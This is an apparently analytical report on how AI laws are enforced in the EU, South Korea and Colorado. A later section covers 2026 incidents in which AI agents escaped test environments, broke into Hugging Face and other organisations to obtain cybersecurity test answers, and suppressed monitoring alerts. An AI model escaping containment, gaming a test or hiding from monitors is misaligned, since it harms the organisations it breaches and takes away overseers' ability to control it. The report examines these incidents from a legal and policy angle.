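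A small staff makes dialogue attractive, because companies do much of the work of explaining their models, but it also makes their claims hard to check. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Four months in, the AI Office has shown that it will ask formal questions, but it has not yet shown how it will respond to an unsatisfactory answer.

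Pressure from Washington also gives the Commission a political reason to prefer dialogue, whatever the merits of a case. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the companies that would face large fines under the AI Act are American.

### Whether the companies shape the rules

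The AI Office settles much of its interpretation of the Act with the companies it supervises, whereas European accounting enforcers settle disputed points with other enforcers. The companies had private workshops while the code was being drafted, sit on the taskforce that interprets it, and explain their own practices in confidential dialogues. Because the AI Office checks signatories mainly against the code, any weakness in the code also weakens enforcement.

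It makes sense to involve the companies because they know far more than anyone else about how their models behave. The AI Office also chose independent experts to write the text, and hundreds of people from outside the industry could comment. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the text was not simply what the industry wanted, though one refusal is weak evidence. A better test would be to compare the published drafts and see which commitments became weaker after the workshops with developers.

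The companies' influence could grow when the code needs updating. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, which is a long time for this technology. The experts who wrote the safety chapter recommended allowing emergency updates that take effect immediately in rare cases. But under the Commission's current procedure, signatories receive the new text to consider and are invited to sign it. A company that finds a stricter version too demanding can decline, and the AI Office, with its small staff, would then have to show that the company's alternative falls short of the law.

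## Postponed duties and suspended fines: the EU's high-risk rules, South Korea and Colorado

The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, but not for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. These are systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get a loan. Six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, a new law postponed them by 16 months. South Korea's first general AI law took effect on time, but the ministry in charge suspended most investigations and fines. The US state of Colorado postponed its first general AI law, then replaced it before it took effect.

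| | What officials delayed | Position in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The duties | Main duties do not apply yet | 2 December 2027 (standalone systems), 2 August 2028 (systems in regulated products) |
| South Korea | Investigations and fines | Duties apply, but the ministry rarely enforces them | 22 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Colorado | The whole law, which legislators then replaced | No duties yet | 1 January 2027 |

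### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let humans oversee the system, but it gives little technical detail. EU product law usually leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, to write them.

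Their joint AI committee drafts a standard and opens it to public comment, and the national members normally vote on the final text. The European Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

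A company may comply without following harmonised standards, but it must then show that its method is good enough. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, calls this more complex and more costly. Following the standards gives a company a greater advantage than developers of general-purpose models get by signing their code of practice. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity.

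The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow it to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The firm still has to work out for itself how to meet the duties on risk management and logging, because the standards on those subjects are not ready.

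### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The legislators did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so the committee spent its first 14 months working towards a law that could still change. The committee missed the deadline. Slides the standards bodies presented to the Council of the European Union give August 2026 as the new deadline, but the Parliament's researchers give August 2025. Only EN 18286 was finished by either date.

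In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, members could skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. These shortcuts suggest that reaching consensus caused much of the delay. The committee had drawn in companies, academics and campaign groups, which CEN and CENELEC described as the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

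Outsiders have still found the process hard to follow. While preparing a report on it, one group asked the Commission which transparency rules bound the standards bodies and how varied the experts' backgrounds were. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). It matters who takes part in writing a standard because it carries more legal weight than a regulator's guidance.

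The Commission gave EN 18286 legal effect by publishing its reference on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The other standards were still in development that month.

The European Commission's guidance was also late. In its answers to companies' questions, it had promised that guidelines on which systems count as high-risk would come out in February 2026. They were still a draft in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). As a result, some companies could not be sure whether the duties would apply to them.

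### From a floating start date to a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would postpone the high-risk duties until the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available and a transition period had passed. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start no more than 16 months late for standalone systems and 12 months late for systems built into products such as medical devices.

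Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Its preamble stresses legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, but does not directly explain the change.

The floating date would have made companies plan around a decision that the Commission had not yet made, and they could have disputed whether the available standards were "sufficient". Some of these companies also help to write the standards, so they would have had a reason to work slowly. Under a fixed date, a company that holds up a standard mainly makes compliance harder for itself.

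The drawback of this certainty is that the duties will wait until December 2027 even if the remaining standards appear early that year, whereas they might have started sooner under the Commission's plan. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem as in 2026 and will ask for another postponement, having seen legislators grant one. The regulation also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale.

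According to the preamble, the rules were postponed partly because member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. It does not specify how many of the 27 were late. The governments responsible for the delay also sit in the Council, which approved the extra time, so they spared themselves the consequences.

### Who waits and who gains

The companies' best argument is that they should not be punished for failing to meet a technical requirement nobody has defined. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports relief among banks, which may use AI to assess credit. A bank that had guessed in 2026 what "appropriate" accuracy meant might have had to rebuild its system when the standard came out.

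The argument does not apply to every duty that the legislators postponed. Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system to help choose staff has to tell the applicants, which requires no technical standard. The legislators could have started simple duties like this one in August 2026 and postponed only the technical ones, so that applicants would at least have known when software had assessed them.

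The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas affected. People in these areas still have rights under the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws. But they usually have to suspect a problem before they can use those rights, whereas the high-risk rules were meant to make providers look for problems before selling a system.

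Some systems will escape the duties for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its provider significantly changes the design after the start date, which the postponement moved to December 2027. A company that first sells a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet them all. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and lenders have no final date. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid large redesigns afterwards. Regulators will have to decide what counts as a "significant" change, probably in a disputed case.

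Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline paid for documents and tests that their competitors can now put off for more than a year. They could not safely stop preparing, because the postponement became law only on 27 July. Most of their work will still be useful, since legislators left the main requirements in place.

In the same regulation, the legislators showed that they would impose an unclear duty quickly if they thought the harm was serious enough. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce such material, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those words, although the preamble gives examples such as filters and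 training the model to refuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation did. Most companies have to do far less to comply with it than with the high-risk rules, which helps to explain the short notice, but the lack of standards alone did not make the legislators wait.

### South Korea: duties in force, investigations suspended

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, only the EU had adopted such a comprehensive AI regime before. The lawyer Andrew Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides the duties into three groups:

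- Companies that offer generative AI or "high-impact" AI have transparency duties, which include telling users that a product relies on AI.
- Developers of the most powerful models have to meet safety requirements.
- Companies that offer high-impact AI, such as systems for hiring or loan decisions, have wider governance duties.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that one system can fall into more than one group. Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026) says that companies must publish key details on their websites and keep records for five years. They need only "endeavour" to assess in advance how a system will affect people's rights. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea. Officials said in September 2025 that this would include OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

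At the same September briefing, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which applies the Act, set out a grace period of at least one year. Companies therefore knew four months before the duties began that they were unlikely to be fined for ignoring them. The ministry has also suspended its fact-finding investigations. The US International Trade Administration describes the exceptions as cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

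The suspended investigations matter more than the suspended fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, a trivial amount for a large developer. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes that the grace period also covers corrective orders, which the ministry can use to make a company change its practices. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying such an order among the offences that carry a fine, so no company can commit that offence while the ministry issues no orders.

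France's CNIL kept inspecting websites during its grace period for cookies, and its findings led to the fine on Google. The Korean ministry has largely given up such inspections and relies on what companies choose to tell it. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the ministry planned to spend the year on consultation and education. The ministry could have suspended only the fines and kept checking, since officials need no special powers to see whether a chatbot tells its users that it is an AI.

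The ministry has issued guidelines on five subjects: which AI counts as high-impact, what companies must do, how to assess a system's impact, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of advanced models. A help desk at the Korea Software Industry Association answers companies' questions. The transparency guidelines came out on 22 January, the day the duties began, so no company could have studied them beforehand and some leniency was fair. But the ministry had had 13 months to prepare since parliament passed the Act in December 2024.

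According to Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the ministry also planned a task force, starting in February 2026, to consider changes to the guidelines and to the Act itself. That was a few weeks after the Act took effect, before the ministry could have learned much from applying it. The ministry appears to have announced no investigation or fine under the Act so far.

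IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published before the Act took effect, argues that the government meant the law to be weak. Its best evidence is that the ministry's own documents describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article also treats the addition of "Strategy" to the National AI Committee's name as important evidence, but the change proves little. South Korea's approach differs from a true moratorium because the duties are law and the ministry can act after a serious accident. But fines are small and there are no routine checks, so a company that ignores the duties risks very little until the ministry ends the grace period, for which it has set no end date.

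### Colorado: two start dates and a replacement

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions about people, for example on jobs, housing or loans. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact every year.

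Colorado's law was to take effect in February 2026, and legislators later moved the date to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. xAI challenged the law in federal court. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the US Department of Justice joined xAI's side. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

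The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. People also have a right to human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The total could far exceed the Korean maximum if courts count each affected person as a separate violation.

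Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws and describes two further changes. The old law could make a developer and the company using its system each liable for an entire loss, whereas the new one divides liability by fault and protects developers from claims over uses they did not intend, market or agree to. The new law also requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which the old law left optional.

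In June 2026 LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court stay was holding up the attorney general's work on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law itself. If the rules are not ready on 1 January, companies will again have duties without knowing the details.

### Whether Colorado's delay produced agreement

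Colorado's delay led to agreement on a weaker law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new text as the result of several years of talks between groups that wanted more regulation, especially to protect consumers, and those worried about its cost to business. The bill passed with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Consumer groups gave up the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. In return, they got a requirement that the attorney general write rules, and duties that courts can apply more easily, because it is much simpler to prove that a company sent no notice than that it failed to take reasonable care.

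It is harder to say how much the delay itself weakened the law. Polis had criticised the 2024 version, and Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the replacement partly to his scrutiny and partly to the federal government's. Either might have led to a repeal even if the law had started on time. But the delay gave opponents two years in which nobody could point to a person the law had protected, though companies also could not show that it had cost as much as they feared.

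In both Colorado and the EU, an approaching deadline seems to have done more to bring agreement than the extra months did. Colorado's legislators had worked on a revision since 2024, but Polis signed the new law less than seven weeks before the old one was due to take effect and 17 days after the judge suspended it. The EU's legislators also finished just before their deadline.

Colorado legislators removed the phrase "reasonable care" before the attorney general or a judge had applied it to anyone, so it was never settled what the phrase required of a company using AI. Businesses that had tried to work it out for themselves lost the most. In *Colorado Replaced Its AI Law*, Tech Jacks Solutions, which sells compliance services, calls programmes built for the 2024 law over-engineered. Some of that work may still help, since Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado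 AI Act* (2026) expects companies to use governance frameworks to manage their legal risks. A European company that prepared early for the high-risk rules was 16 months early, but a Colorado company that did the same spent money preparing for duties that never came into force.

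## The AI agent incidents of 2026: an EU inquiry and a California lawsuit

The EU, South Korea and Colorado could choose when to start enforcing their AI laws. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and regulators had to respond before anyone had settled whether the new laws covered such break-ins. The European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general statutes that are much older than the AI industry.

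### How governments found out

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that an agent had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California later said that about 700 agents had taken part and that the attack had lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer datasets (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI said it realised that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

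Anthropic later reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

Governments depended on the companies to tell them about the incidents, and the companies did not always notice them quickly. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

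### Why California's AI safety law did not apply

California already had a law for the most advanced models, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Under the law as signed, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

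Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has a point, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of large-scale harm. However, OpenAI could still have argued that this attack did not raise that risk.

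SB 53 set a precise reporting threshold, which gave developers fair notice of when they had to report. The threshold did not cover the first major incident, because the drafters had pictured a different kind of harm. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack did more than the earlier debate over the bill to bring the company and the legislators together.

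### The Commission's questions

The Commission at first presented the incidents as a danger that its law already covered. On 24 August Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Act provided safeguards against hostile actors (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*). Her statement did not quite fit the summer's incidents, since no hostile actor had directed the agents. In September the EU still maintained that regulators had the tools they needed, but legal experts told Soares they were unsure how far the regulators' powers extended.

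On 9 October, Virkkunen gave the AI Act's Scientific Panel more detail about what the AI Office was asking the providers of the most advanced models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), one question was whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape. Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

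In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisation, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that both companies had replied and that officials were assessing the answers.

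### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The legal dispute concerns models that a company is still developing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research before that point. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exemption puts the summer's tests outside the Act. If they are right, the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model, however dangerous the tests are.

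The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans suggested that the Commission could get round the exemption if the incidents showed that the companies had failed to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support. It requires providers of advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from development, as well as from sale and use. Including development would make little sense if developers could ignore those risks until release.

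The two provisions can be reconciled if the duty applies to companies that already have an advanced model on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and including the provider's later work on it. If OpenAI's experimental versions were developed from a model it was already selling, the Commission could argue that the exemption ended when that model went on sale. If they were a new model, OpenAI would have the better argument. The Commission needs internal documents to tell which is true, so the information requests would be useful even if the companies were right about the law.

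The coalition of American attorneys general that demanded answers from OpenAI described the facts differently from California. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, while California describes experimental versions that should have stayed inside a research environment. This difference may not matter much in the United States, but it could decide the case in Europe.

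The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents reached real computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to stay inside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission would have to argue that a laboratory test becomes real-world testing when containment fails, which stretches the definition.

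OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers promise to report a model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code shows what a careful developer considered reasonable, but a voluntary document cannot extend the Act to activities legislators left out. French judges applied similar reasoning when they struck down the CNIL's ban on cookie walls.

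OpenAI has a further defence because the attack on Hugging Face ended before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission could more easily punish OpenAI for failing to assess risk, if that failure continued after 2 August, than for the attack itself.

If the Act does not apply, the organisations whose systems the agents entered will have to rely on national law. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, talks to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps this left.

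### What California wants from OpenAI

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for documents, on 30 September. He sued less than seven weeks later, on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first lawsuit by a US state over the incident.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its title, and SB 53 is not one of them. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is the state's law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Air pollution is a typical example. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a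 business practice that violates another statute can also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the allegedly unlawful practices and remove the danger. It also asks for restitution, any profits from those practices, and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a violation for each person who read a misleading promise about safety, the total could be far larger. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations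 by Johnson & Johnson, which had misled doctors and patients about surgical mesh, and imposed $344 million in penalties. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million.

OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

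Bonta's office disputes the last claim. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them. The gap could partly reflect different definitions of an incident, but only the full records would show whether it does.

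The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Google also admitted that their models had entered outside systems. The SEC faced similar criticism over its choice of crypto defendants. But the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and a test case has to start with someone. The Commission partly avoided the problem by questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic.

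### What the state has to prove

The claim that OpenAI misled people is easier to decide. The state says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. A judge can compare those promises with the records without deciding how good a test environment has to be. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice of its duty to tell the truth.

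If the state wins only on this claim, other developers will learn to promise less but will learn little about safeguards. The SEC similarly used Coinbase's own screening questionnaire against the company. SB 53 limits this effect in California by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

The nuisance claim raises the harder question of what a developer owes strangers when it tests a dangerous model. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta's simple answer: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." Everyone in the industry accepts this principle, but they disagree about what "proper" means, which the statute does not define.

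OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed one company and did not interfere with a public right. It could also say that it has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access, so there is no danger left to remove. The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next, and points to the number of incidents and to attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

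The state supports its case with much of what OpenAI disclosed. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research paper on how capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that candour is risky, which is the conflict between reporting and liability that Hoefer described. But the state could not have learned of the 80 incidents without the power to demand an answer, since OpenAI had published only a third of that number.

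### What each route can produce

The Commission's inquiry will mostly produce documents at first, and the public may never see them. If the AI Office finds a weakness, it can negotiate binding changes with the company. These changes can come quickly and cover technical details that no judge would want to decide. But they leave other developers guessing, as Ireland's private talks with AI companies did, unless the Commission publishes what it agreed.

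California's lawsuit is public from the start. The two sides can demand evidence from each other and question witnesses under oath, and some of that evidence may come out at trial. The state can obtain an order requiring specific safeguards. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other California judges. An interpretation of the law that covers the whole industry would have to come from an appeals court.

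If the lawsuit misses that goal, the most likely reason is a settlement, as happened in Ireland's case against X. OpenAI has a strong reason to settle, since a trial would expose its internal records. Bonta could reduce the loss by insisting on a published agreement that describes the safeguards and explains why the state considers them necessary.

### How long each may take, and what a defeat would cost

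Euronews reported the Commission's inquiry 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the California lawsuit came 17 weeks after the announcement. These intervals give little indication of when either case will end. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later, and a company can then spend years contesting a fine in court. The AI Act case could take longer because its first question is whether the law applies.

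California's cases under the same statutes have been slow. The state sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 and won at trial in 2020, and the US Supreme Court declined the company's last appeal in 2023. Santa Clara County and other local governments sued paint makers in 2000 over lead paint as a public nuisance and settled for $305 million in 2019. AI developers replace their leading models several times a year, so a ruling in 2030 would concern test methods no longer in use. A judge can order temporary measures much sooner, but the state would first have to show that the danger is continuing.

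A defeat would hurt the Commission more. If the EU's judges held that the exemption covers every test before release, the AI Office would lose its influence in all 27 member states over the stage at which these incidents happened, until legislators changed the Act. It would also have committed part of its small staff to the case. The companies know this, which strengthens their position in any negotiation. The Commission can reduce the risk by basing its case on models that are already for sale.

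A defeat for California would be easier to repair. A trial judge who rejected the nuisance claim could still accept the claim about misleading promises, and legislators could lower the reporting threshold in SB 53 without waiting for an appeal. But a published appeal decision against the state would discourage other attorneys general from suing, and developers would cite it.

Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuit has stopped any tests so far. The companies are still testing, and the people exposed to the tests have no way of knowing when the next one will run.

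### The suit that regulators did not bring

On 12 November, four days before California sued, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which Bonta also uses, and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

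Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, a rule that has applied to private parties since 2004. In 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to fight the practice. Warnings about a future catastrophe would not be enough by themselves. The nonprofits also want far more than the state does, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry's research.

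Bonta cannot settle the nonprofits' case or decide when a judge hears it. The companies' lawyers will probably ask for an early dismissal, so that case could produce the first ruling on whether developing a dangerous model is an unfair business practice. If the nonprofits lose because the judge thinks legislators should make such decisions, OpenAI will use the ruling against the state. A regulator that waits for a shared position has the same problem, because anyone with the right to sue can ask a court to interpret the law first.

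## Weighing early action against delay

Regulators of cookies, crypto-assets and AI all had to choose between acting before they understood a technology and waiting until companies depended on it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, called this problem the dilemma of control. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains it with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, too much else depended on cars for change to be easy.

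*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses the political problem that people and companies with a stake in a technology defend it. But regulators have controlled many new sources of pollution well, because they already understood how the pollutants did harm. They have had more trouble with broad, loosely defined technologies, a description that fits general-purpose AI.

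Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at little expense. An information request fits that description much better than a large fine.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | How unclear the rule was | Regulators applying the same text | Harm that continued meanwhile | Did the action survive? | What changed in practice |
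|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: grace period for cookies, then fines | Clear on prior consent, unclear on what counted as consent | National authorities across the EU | Sites treated scrolling as consent for 21 months | Yes, except the ban on cookie walls | Google and other sites made refusal easier |
| Italy: emergency ban on ChatGPT | Unclear on training, clearer on privacy notices | National authorities across the EU | Little in Italy, more elsewhere | Yes | OpenAI added a notice, an opt-out and an age check |
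| Italy: €15 million fine on OpenAI | Mostly clear | National authorities across the EU | Little, as OpenAI had already made most changes | No, a court annulled it | Little |
| EU: shared opinion on AI models, and Irish talks with Meta | Very unclear | National authorities across the EU | Developers used personal data for two years without a common answer | Yes | Meta delayed and changed its training |
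| US: SEC lawsuits over crypto-assets | Clear for some token sales, unclear for exchanges | One | Investors lost billions, partly to fraud | Partly; new leaders dropped most open cases | The SEC published a full interpretation only in 2026 |
| US: order against the lender PHH | Official advice had allowed the payments | One | Disputed, as the payments may have been lawful | No | PHH never paid the $109 million |
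| US: order against Rytr | Unclear for makers of writing tools | One | Possible fake reviews | No, the FTC set it aside | Rytr lost a feature for about a year |
| Europe: shared opinion on Greek bonds | Partly unclear | All national accounting enforcers | Investors could not compare accounts for almost four months | Yes | Companies' later losses were largely consistent |
| AI safety institutes: voluntary tests | No binding rule | None, but ten members agreed on methods | Companies released models with weak safeguards | No order to challenge | Anthropic strengthened some defences |
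| EU: a year without fines for general-purpose models | Clear on training summaries, unclear on systemic risk | One, for 27 countries | Some developers published incomplete summaries or none | Yes, fining powers began on time | 21 companies have signed the code |
| EU: postponed high-risk duties | Unclear without technical standards | National authorities in 27 countries | Job applicants and borrowers lack the new protections | Legislators moved the start to December 2027 | One standard is finished |
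| South Korea: suspended investigations and fines | Partly unclear | One | Nobody routinely checks compliance | Yes | No visible enforcement |
| Colorado: postponed AI law | "Reasonable care" had no settled meaning | One | The law protected nobody | No, legislators replaced it | Narrower duties start in January 2027 |
| EU: questions about AI agents | Unclear whether the law covers tests | One, for 27 countries | Companies keep testing | Undecided | OpenAI and Anthropic have replied |
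| California: lawsuit against OpenAI | Unclear what safeguards a developer owes strangers | One | Companies keep testing | Undecided | OpenAI says it has tightened its tests |

Few early actions failed because a court thought the regulator had misread the law, though the order against PHH and part of the Ripple case did. The Court of Rome annulled the Italian fine because the wrong authority had imposed it. New leaders at the SEC abandoned the crypto cases, and new leaders at the FTC abandoned the Rytr order. To judge whether its case will last, a regulator therefore has to consider the next election and any rival authority, as well as the strength of its legal argument.

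Delays usually lasted longer than officials had promised. The CNIL's 12-month delay lasted 21 months, the standards bodies missed their deadline for the AI Act, and Colorado postponed its law's start date, then dropped the law. But the accounting enforcers, who already met regularly, settled the Greek bond question in 16 weeks, and the AI Office received its fining powers on schedule.

The quickest protection came from urgent measures that stopped a practice without punishing anyone. Italy's ban on ChatGPT and Ireland's court application against X both worked within weeks, though neither set a precedent.

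A shared position is worth more when many regulators apply the same text and can disagree about it, as European authorities did over cookie walls. The SEC, by contrast, could have published its own interpretation of the Howey test years earlier without negotiating with anyone.

These are prominent cases, so they overstate how often disputes reach court or the newspapers. A company that read some guidance, changed its product and never heard from the regulator again left almost no record.

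### An illustrative test

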